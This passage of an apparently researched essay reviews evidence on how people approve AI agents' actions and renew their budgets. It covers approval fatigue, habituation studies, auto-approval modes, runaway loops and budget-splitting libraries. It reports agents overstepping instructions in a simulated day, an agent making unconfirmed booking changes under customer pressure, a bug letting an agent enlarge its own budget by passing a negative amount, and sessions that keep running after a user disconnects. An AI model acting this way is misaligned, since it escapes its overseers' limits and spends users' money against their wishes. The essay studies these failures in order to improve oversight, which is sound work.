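- One group approved or refused every action.
- In another, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
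- The third group set standing rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information, each person chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
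| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a request appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model's review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

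The rules had little effect because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when the request appeared.

It is less clear why this group approved so much. Its 67% approval rate covers only actions for which people had chosen "ask me first", and those who objected most may have chosen "never". But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even counting the actions that "never" rules could have stopped, 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, against 40% among people asked to approve every action. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

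In its review, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. A monitor that warns the maintainer about a bad night will likewise save her money only if she acts on the warning.

### "Ask me first" and the cumulative cap

Yan distinguishes between expressing a preference for deciding case by case ("Ask me first") and committing to a rule that settles the matter in advance ("Never").

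Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar situations, such as whether the assistant should buy an optional extra they hadn't requested. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group answered "never", chose "ask me first" as the rule for that category, and later received a request for the matching action. They approved 24 of these requests. Some may have had good reasons, since a real offer of a $25 lounge pass is easier to judge than a hypothetical purchase. Still, the result is close to the pause view's prediction that people will accept one at a time what they rejected in advance.

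Telling the agent to ask before each further $100 is an "ask me first" rule, and capping total spending at $500 is a "never" rule for the sixth $100. Suppose the maintainer believes at the outset that the improvements are worth no more than $500. If she tells the agent to ask each time, she puts off deciding whether to stop until the bill reaches $500, when she has an encouraging summary in front of her. If she sets a cap that she cannot easily lift, she decides at the start, while she is thinking about the whole project.

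Committing in advance to "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but it also blocked 11 that the participants' own requests required. A cap could similarly stop a chain one night before it produced something valuable. Participants set their rules without knowing what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to want to leave some decisions for later.

Yan suggests narrower rules and one-time exceptions instead of a choice between "never" and constant requests. These should be easier to write for money than for privacy. The maintainer could let the harness renew automatically up to $300, require her approval between $300 and $500, and make it stop at $500.

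The experiment also supports asking every time. The people who were asked to approve every action received the most requests and blocked the most overreach. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the overreach, so their answers depended heavily on the action, as the veto view requires. Nearly a third of the overreach they approved was the call to the airport, which many of them probably found helpful. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the overreach.

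If the maintainer independently approved each undeserving renewal 40% of the time, a chain that had gone permanently wrong would cost her about $68 more on average. At 67%, it would cost about $200. Both are much less than the $900 that an approver would lose by granting 90% of requests without looking. But Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes and had no real money at stake, so their rates may not hold for someone who approves requests for months.

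### Attention over days and weeks

Research on security warnings has followed people for longer. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues built an app store and told students it had no connection with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed three apps on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app required.

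The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. A quiz confirmed that they knew which four. The instructions also warned that they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings per weekday, or roughly 70 each over the three weeks. They rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start but only 64% by the end. The rejection rate fell to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warning kept changing its colours, symbols and animations.

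The listed permissions changed from app to app in both groups, so new information in a familiar format did not keep people attentive. The maintainer's morning summary may have the same weakness if it reports different work each day in the same layout.

None of the apps did any harm, so the students may simply have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were harmless for both groups, yet the group with varied warnings stayed more careful. This difference is good evidence that habituation contributed, but false alarms could still explain part of the decline in both groups. Similarly, a maintainer whose agent has run well for eleven nights has some reason to expect it to run well on the twelfth.

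In a separate experiment, the researchers showed 15 people the same set of warnings four times a day for five days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it also fell over the week. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier brain-imaging study by the same group (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure.

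The overnight recovery suggests that attention should decline more slowly with one request each morning than with many requests in an hour. At one request a day, the maintainer would need more than two months to see as many requests as the students saw warnings. If the harness required her approval for each $1, she would pass that number before the agent had spent its first $100.

### Careful checking that misses the fault

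Approvers can also miss a fault while paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it contained a silent defect, which the supplied tests did not catch.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the defect. In five cases, a participant ran a test that revealed the defect but did not recognise what the result meant.

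A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but one correct task afterward may have been enough to undo that caution. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between them, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had actually worked, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better what to check. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that the maintainer would benefit from occasionally inspecting an old night's work thoroughly and comparing what she finds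 with the summary she approved.

Six tasks are too few to show what happens to someone who supervises agents for a year. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports rising approval among experienced reviewers of agents' code. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research on automation that long use also erodes the skills supervision requires. Some work on agents assumes that supervision gets worse instead of measuring whether it does. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), for example, models an approver who is tired by the three-hundredth request and approves a malicious action hidden among routine ones.

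### What the request shows

A renewal request can be reasonable on its own and still complete something the approver would have refused as a whole. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied the equivalent problem for actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the instruction.

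Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
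| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts at all. Moving from the log to the combined effect reduced forbidden approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more, so this step might have made no difference. The hardest cases were those in which the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In these cases, people still approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the two fuller displays.

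A request for "another $100 to continue improving the program" resembles the short description. A fuller request would quote the maintainer's original instruction, state that this grant would bring the total to $1,200, and say which larger change the next night's work would complete. Hossain and colleagues did not test a running total, but their results suggest it is promising, and it would be easy to try.

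Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, and compared one check at the end with checks at intermediate points. The researchers used a model to place the intermediate checks so as to minimise expected total time, weighing the time each check takes against the work an unnoticed error would spoil. People finished 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This favours stopping an agent partway over letting it run to the end, though the advantage could disappear if people stopped checking carefully.

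### From actions to budgets

Bad requests were much more common in these experiments than they would be in most real chains. They made up 37% of the app store warnings, 39% of the simulated day's actions and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests. Two-thirds of the Python tasks began with faulty code. An approver who sees a bad request once a month has less reason to look for one, so she may miss more of them. Having real money at stake could make her miss fewer. The maintainer loses $100 by approving a useless night, while Yan's participants lost nothing by approving a lounge pass.

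Refusing a budget also disrupts more work than refusing an action. Participants who turned down the lounge pass still got their ride to the airport, and the assistant carried on with the rest of the day. If the maintainer turns down another $100, all work on the program stops, perhaps with a change half finished. People who can easily refuse an unwanted extra may find it much harder to refuse a renewal.

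## Records of how people approve agents' work in use

The longest of those experiments lasted three weeks. Records from working software projects cover months of decisions by people who had to live with the results. But these records concern agents' actions and code, not their budgets, so they apply to renewals only by analogy.

### Reviewers who became more approving

A coding agent usually submits a finished change to a shared program as a pull request, a proposal that a person can approve, send back for changes or comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in 2025, mostly from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. They worked on widely followed public projects and submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

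| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented on only | 61% | 52% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by about half, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. The typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so one different decision could change that person's approval rate for one half by about 12 percentage points. The average across 400 people is much more reliable than any one person's change.

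Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests, but they rarely refused one outright. Most often they commented without deciding. When the maintainer's agent requests another $100, her only middle option is to attach conditions to the money.

### Earned trust, workload or habit

The rise has at least three possible explanations. Reviewers may have learned to trust agents more after seeing good results. They may have approved more because requests were piling up. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews. If the maintainer approves more often because her agent has earned it, her twelfth decision is as sound as her second and the budget still limits the agent, but if she approves out of habit, the budget probably no longer does.

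The researchers made four checks that rule out some simpler accounts:

- For each reviewer, they tested whether experience or the calendar date better predicted approval. Experience did, and the date added little.
- The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not approving more because the changes had become smaller.
- In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.
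- Among people who reviewed the work of several agents, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. An improvement in one product would not produce this pattern, although the numbers were small.

None of the four checks rules out earned trust. The companies behind all the main agents updated them during 2025, so every agent's code may have improved without changing in size. The code could also improve with experience, as people learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them. Approval would then rise with experience for every agent, but not for human colleagues, even if reviewers stayed just as careful. Reviewers also gain experience as time passes, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the effects of experience and time well.

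The main evidence for the workload explanation is that the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting, so reviewers could have taken longer to get to each request and then read it more quickly. But longer delays were only weakly associated with approval (a correlation of 0.08), and the association could easily be due to chance.

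*Habituation at the Gate* favours habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because of how the number of review comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left about half a comment fewer per review than before, while those whose rate stayed level left about as many. The paper argues that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

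A fall in the number of inline comments doesn't by itself show that reviewers are making less effort. Inline comments often point out faults, so a reviewer who was just as attentive as before would leave fewer of them on better code and approve more of it.

A direct measure of code quality would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they had none. They could have counted how often someone later had to repair or undo an approved change. If this happened more often as reviewers gained experience, habituation would be the better explanation, but if the rate fell or stayed level, the reviewers were probably right to approve more.

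The data also include only pull requests that somebody reviewed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites repository studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review, though reviewers took more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The 400 reviewers may therefore be more careful than the average person who receives an agent's work.

### From approving to watching

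People can also supervise an agent by watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, whose default settings at the time required the user to approve each action. Users could switch to full auto-approval and could interrupt at any moment. Anthropic measured the work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

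People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (exceeded by only one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

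Experienced users give an agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. Anthropic suggests that this is because their way of supervising changes. New users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, more auto-approval does not mean less oversight.

The reading is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. Someone who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt Claude to stop an action they could once have refused when asked. We would need to add refusals and interruptions together to know whether people intervened more overall. Some interruptions also don't catch a mistake. People gave missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people simply wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic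 adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Experienced users may also have differed from casual users from the beginning. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions shared by open-source developers. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and this rate was stable over time. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because the rate across all users can stay steady even if each person interrupts more often as they gain experience. The 99.9th percentile for turn length was 55 minutes.

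These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, according to a language model's labels of the logs. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code that the user kept. But someone who types a correction usually also sends the agent back to work. The maintainer might similarly reply, "Yes, but leave the file parser alone tonight." Her reply changes what the agent does next but doesn't limit the length of the chain. A log would count it as an approval, although she had read the summary and altered the plan.

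The move towards watching agents weakens the main safeguard in the veto view, that an agent stops if its approver does nothing. A watched agent that nobody interrupts continues until its budget runs out.

Watching can work well for turns of 45 seconds, or even 45 minutes, if someone is at the screen, but the maintainer's agent works while she is asleep. If she is used to supervising agents by interrupting them during the day, she may treat the morning request as a formality because she feels able to step in later, even though the morning is the only time she reliably looks. Anthropic also estimated that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks on its public API (the service through which other companies use its models), but in only 67% on highly complex ones. People may therefore supervise agents least on the kind of work that needs long chains.

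Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and argues that people should instead be able to intervene when it matters. A nightly budget is compatible with that advice. The user makes one decision after the agent has worked for hours, and the agent is guaranteed to be idle when the user makes it.

### How little an approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and describes an "approval fatigue" in which they stop paying close attention. Users may be fatigued in this way, but the acceptance rate is not enough to establish it.

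Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad, and its user approves 930. Her 70 refusals could include all 50 bad requests and 20 harmless ones. If she refused at random, she would stop only about three or four of the bad requests and approve the other 46 or 47.

A check can approve nearly every action and still catch most of the bad ones. In Anthropic's tests, its automated check, a pair of model-based filters that can stand in for the human approver, blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and 83% of actions in which an agent had actually overstepped its instructions. The 83% is a rough figure because there were only 52 such actions. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 requests.

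| | Requests approved | Bad requests stopped, out of 50 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 93% | 50 | 20 |
| User who refuses at random | 93% | 3.5 on average | 66.5 on average |
| Automated check | 95.5% | 41.5 on average | 3.8 on average |

The automated check approves more requests than either user and still stops most of the bad ones. An approval rate is informative only if we know how many requests should have been refused. If 100 of the 1,000 requests had been bad, at least 30 bad ones would have been approved, since there were only 70 refusals.

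Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has since reported a higher figure, with users approving 97% of permission prompts. That could mean users are paying less attention or models are behaving better. The same post reports an experiment that measured attention directly, in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual prompts with its automated check. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

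Many users avoid deciding on each request. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without asking them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These choices resemble automatic renewal more than careless approval, because no request reaches the person.

According to the post, users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People who approve nearly every individual command can evidently be demanding when they see a whole plan before work begins. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, and the agent can propose another.

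A renewal request has something in common with each of these. The list of improvements the maintainer receives in the morning is a kind of plan, but it arrives with a night's work already done, and the easiest answer is yes. If she granted every renewal with the same probability, the earlier formula would give an average chain of 33 episodes at 97%, 14 at 93% and fewer than 3 at 61%, the acceptance rate for plans. That last average is probably too low even if she treats renewals like plans, because people who reject a plan often want a better one rather than an end to the work. Nobody yet knows where real renewals fall in this range.

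### The missing records of renewals

Decisions about extending an agent's work must be common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 39% said they often reached a usage limit before completing a task. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check with them when its use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the other developers.

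People may want agents to ask for approval and still not consider each request carefully. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was similar for those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code (61%) and for the rest (67%). Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The maintainer could face the same pressure if refusing $100 meant finishing a half-built feature herself.

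Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Heavier use does not seem to explain the difference, which remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A renewal request could include one, showing what the agent changed while spending the previous $100.

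All of this is self-reported, and people may not judge their own attention well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, but the survey did not measure whether they did.

No published dataset appears to record what people decide when an agent's budget runs out. The largest relevant collection, described in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. Its telemetry includes the timing of every model call, the number of tokens, the tools used and whether each call succeeded. A researcher could tell from such data that an agent stopped and later resumed, but not whether anyone had weighed the cost of continuing.

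The research newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month. Employees can ask for more, and the company considers each request separately. This is very close to the maintainer's arrangement, but the newsletter gives no approval rate. Uber could presumably tell from its own records how often it approves requests, and whether it treats an employee's fifth request the same way as the first.

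Figures on overspending are easier to find, but they don't measure how people approve agents' work. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of survey respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets (a figure unrelated to Anthropic's 93%). The survey figure doesn't distinguish between organisations where managers approved a series of extensions, those where they approved one large increase, and those where nobody noticed until the bill arrived.

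Anecdotes suggest that some renewals involve very little thought. In *Get rid of agent limit*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, users complain that the agent stops after 25 actions. One advises the others to type "continue", and another describes constantly telling the agent that the limit no longer applies. These users may have had good reason to go on, since 25 actions is not many. Users who are happy with the limit are also less likely to post about it. If Cursor logged such replies, a researcher could count them. When software resumes the work automatically, as with a Claude Code setting that Anthropic (2026) calls "Auto-continue when limits reset", nobody makes a decision at that point that could be counted.

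## How products renew budgets, and what has gone wrong

Products offer several ways to renew an agent's work that fall between a user typing "continue" and software resuming by itself. Some prompt a person at every renewal, and others never do.

| Form of renewal | Who or what decides | Basis for the decision | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit, then a question | The user, every time | The conversation so far | The agent waits |
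| Several steps approved at once | The user, once per batch | What the user knew before the batch began | The agent finishes the batch |
| Loop until a test passes | The harness | The test result and the remaining budget | The agent continues until it passes or the budget runs out |
| Goal that stays open | The agent | Its own judgment of whether it has finished | The agent continues |
| Scheduled wake-up | A clock | The time | The agent wakes anyway |
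| Balance that refills itself | The payment system | A low balance | The card pays |

The veto view relies on the agent stopping by default at every renewal. Only a step limit followed by a question about whether to continue provides that. Batches and loops also stop, but at a limit someone chose earlier.

### From a question to an autopilot

By default, the agent in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code can make 25 requests before it has to stop, according to the editor's *AI settings reference*. The editor then asks the user whether to continue. The user can scroll back through the work before answering, but the limit doesn't depend on the task, so the agent may have to stop halfway through an edit, when continuing is almost always sensible. A user who is tired of being asked can raise the limit to 250 and be asked a tenth as often.

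In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) announced Autopilot, a mode that avoids such interruptions. Agents in this mode approve their own actions, retry after errors and work until the task is complete. Techzine reported that a June release enabled Autopilot by default for everyone, although users still have to select it for a session. According to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Autopilot also answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work. If the maintainer's agent asked at 2 a.m. whether to keep supporting an old file format, the software would answer and the agent would carry on without waiting for her.

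The agent then has to judge when it has finished. Techzine reports that Microsoft considers this one of the hardest things for an autonomous agent, because stopping early leaves work incomplete and stopping late wastes tokens and time. An experimental version gives the judgment to a separate small model, which checks after each turn whether the original request is complete and guides the next turn if it isn't. This could work well for a request like "fix these five bugs", but "improve the program" has no point at which either model could correctly call it complete.

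AutoGPT, an open-source agent that attracted wide attention in 2023, predates these products and had a continuous mode in which it acted without asking the user for authorization. A separate setting limited how many steps it could take in that mode. A user who set the limit to ten approved ten steps at once. They could have had a fair idea of the first step, but the other nine depended on results that did not exist yet. The user guide warned that without a limit the agent might "run forever", and the user had to press Ctrl+C to stop it.

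The guide marked continuous mode with a skull and advised against using it. Visual Studio Code shows a warning the first time someone selects Autopilot, but lists it in an ordinary menu. Agents have improved a great deal since 2023, so giving a current one freedom that would have been reckless then may be reasonable. But the improvement does not make the mode limit the agent any more than it did before.

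### Loops, goals and wake-ups

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, describe an open-source harness with three ways to keep an agent working:

- In *autonomous mode*, the harness runs a test after every turn. If the test fails, the agent receives some of its output and tries again, until it passes or reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time.
- A *goal* stays in force from one stretch of work to the next until the agent marks it complete.
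- A *heartbeat* starts a turn at scheduled times.

Suppose the maintainer wants her program to convert a large file in under ten seconds. In autonomous mode, she could make that the test and allow 200 turns. After each failure, the harness would renew the work based on the measured time, not on anything the agent wrote in a summary, and it would stop after 200 turns even if she never looked. She would need to choose the test carefully, since an agent could meet the target by leaving out a slow but necessary step.

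If she set "make the converter faster" as a goal instead, the agent would decide when it was fast enough. It might stop too soon, as Anthropic's coding agents sometimes did, or never stop.

A heartbeat has no natural end. If the maintainer woke her agent every hour to look for new bug reports, at 50 cents a time, she would pay $12 a day, or $4,380 a year. Each wake-up looks cheap, and the next one starts on schedule whether or not the last one found anything.

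Of the three mechanisms, Karten and colleagues describe an explicit budget only for autonomous mode, though the harness lets researchers set resource limits when they evaluate an agent. The harness also adds up the resources used by an agent and all its helpers, so delegating work does not hide resource use. Disconnecting from a session does not stop it, so an agent could keep running long after a user closes the window and assumes it has stopped.

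The harness kept one agent working for 85.5 hours to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. This task is as open-ended as the maintainer's, but a result counted as a record only if it held on average across eight training runs. The agent set 19 records. Anyone deciding whether to extend the run could have checked the list of confirmed improvements to see whether the agent was still making them.

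Some agents start working because their user is away. Software periodically checks whether anyone is using the agent and, if nobody seems to be, tells it to choose something to explore. A chain of sessions would normally end when nobody is there to approve the next one, but here the approver's absence triggers another session. Each session can have a strict limit and still leave a report and a task list for the next.

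### A wallet that refilled itself

Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with an AI agent had cost him $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins had set his token wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty.

The payment system refilled the wallet automatically, so the $1,000 determined the size of each charge but didn't limit the total. He found out because he happened to open a dashboard. With $100 refills, the total would have been the same, spread over more charges, unless the extra notifications on his phone had made him look sooner.

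Jenkins told Lichtenberg that many of his staff reach limits and have to ask for approval, but he has no such limit. Their arrangement is like the maintainer's $100, while his is like automatic renewal with no cumulative cap. People who run their own projects are often in his position because nobody else has to approve their spending.

He was involved at least some of the time, and remembers telling the agent that he liked what it was doing and wanted more, then realizing that he did not want the result at all. He also blames much of the waste on the agent's own mistakes. As the pause view predicts, an approver can evidently be present throughout, agree to each step and still dislike the result.

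This is one executive's account of one weekend, and he found the bill only "pretty annoying". Bills can be much larger when nobody sets a cap. Lichtenberg mentions a report that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after it gave people access without usage limits.

### Loops that no limit covers

A chain can also renew itself because of a programming mistake. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could call a model, a tool or another agent over and over without an effective limit. They built a scanner that examines a program without running it:

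1. The scanner translates the code into a common form, because the same behavior looks different in each of the eight frameworks (toolkits for building agents) that it covers.
2. It maps how each part of the program leads to others and picks out cycles that reach a costly operation, such as a model call, or keep adding to stored information.
3. It checks whether a firm limit, for example on turns, retries or time, covers the whole cycle.
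4. A language model looks at the remaining cases and removes those that the code shows to be harmless.

The scanner first found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model's review reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the projects searched. In 65 of the 68, the loop could run up the bill for model calls.

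Many of these loops had an exit that depended on what the model did. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the program called the model again whenever it returned an empty answer, each time adding an instruction to respond with "a real output". A model that kept returning empty answers would have kept the loop going, with each call longer than the last. Hou and colleagues do not count this kind of exit as a limit. By the same standard, a goal that lasts until the agent marks it complete has no limit either.

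A limit in the wrong place does not help either. For instance, a cap on one agent's turns does not stop an outer loop from calling that agent repeatedly. The maintainer's harness would have the same fault if it stopped her agent at $100 and then automatically restarted it.

The frameworks already offer limits on turns or iterations, so the fix is often a single setting. Developers leave it out, turn it off or apply it to the wrong part of the program. The maintainer could ask a coding agent to check her harness, but it might miss faults. When Hou and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex the 264 projects, it found 50 of the 68 faults and raised many more alarms than the scanner did. The comparison is biased toward the scanner, because all 68 faults were ones the scanner had already found.

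The 0.7% figure probably underestimates the share of projects with such faults, because the scanner detects only loops that are visible in the structure of the code, and nobody knows how many it missed. But a confirmed fault means only that the code permits an endless loop. The researchers read the programs without observing whether any looped endlessly, so their counts cannot show how often such a loop has cost anyone money.

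### Caps that stop the service

In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that services which charge by use should have a hard cap, meaning they cut customers off when their monthly spending reaches a set amount. A soft cap only sends a warning, and he points out that a midnight email is useless to someone who is asleep, as the maintainer would be, while a program spends thousands of dollars.

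The main objection to caps is that businesses do not want their applications to fail when a budget runs out. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would probably prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. Those who disagree could tick a clearly worded box to remove the cap and accept the charges. Going without a cap would then be a deliberate choice, which it is not for many people today.

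His reply depends on what he expects customers to prefer, and for some businesses he is surely wrong. A shop whose website fails on its busiest day could lose far more than $10,000 in sales. But the objection is much weaker for an agent working overnight, because stopping it usually only delays the job until morning. The case is harder when one account pays for both, since a runaway agent could use up the money that keeps the website running.

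Recent products partly separate the two. In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced caps that apply to particular services within a project. Amazon Web Services followed in September with a monthly limit for each project, at first for a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month. Willison gives no figures on how often customers raise a cap after reaching it, which would show whether the cap limits their spending or only prompts them to approve more.

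A monthly cap also renews itself, so it limits the rate of spending but not the total. If the maintainer set one at $500, it would stop her agent after five nights, but the agent could start again on the first of the next month and spend $6,000 in a year. To cap the total, the software would have to add up all spending on the job across months.

### Budgets that agents cannot enlarge

A limit on one agent can fail when that agent passes work to others. Suppose the maintainer's agent has $100 and starts three helpers. If each helper receives a copy of the budget, the four agents can spend $400 in total. If the agent has to divide its $100 with the helpers, the total stays at $100 however many it starts.

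*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that divides budgets this way. A budget can cover tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent hands work to a helper, the library subtracts the helper's share from the agent's own budget, and any resource that is limited for the agent must also be limited for the helper.

An early version accepted negative amounts, which defeated this rule. An agent with 100 tool calls could hand over −50 and end up with 150. The same version let an agent continue after it had used up its dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in the next release. The dollar budget can still fail if developers are careless, because the library has no built-in model prices and relies on the application to report every charge in dollars. If the application reports nothing, the budget never falls.

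The experiments on Concordat tested a different feature, a rule that the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a customer's airline booking. Simulated customers pressed the agent to skip this step. An ordinary Claude Haiku 5.5 agent with the rule in its instructions still made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs. The Concordat agent made none, because the library withheld the tools for changing a booking until the customer's latest message contained a word such as "yes".

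The zero follows from the design, since Sikaroudi used the same test to unlock the tools and to count violations. The ordinary agent's 29 failures are more informative, because they suggest that telling an agent to stop at $100 is a much weaker limit than having software stop it. Nobody tested the budgets in these experiments, so the only evidence about them is how the code works and the bug that showed how it could fail.

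*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness with stricter accounting. One agent lends another a budget of *fuel*, measured in model calls, and the harness refuses any loan larger than the lender has left. A helper cannot start with wider permissions than the agent that created it, and no agent can edit the record of its own permissions and fuel. Permissions and budgets therefore cannot grow as agents create helpers and those helpers create their own.

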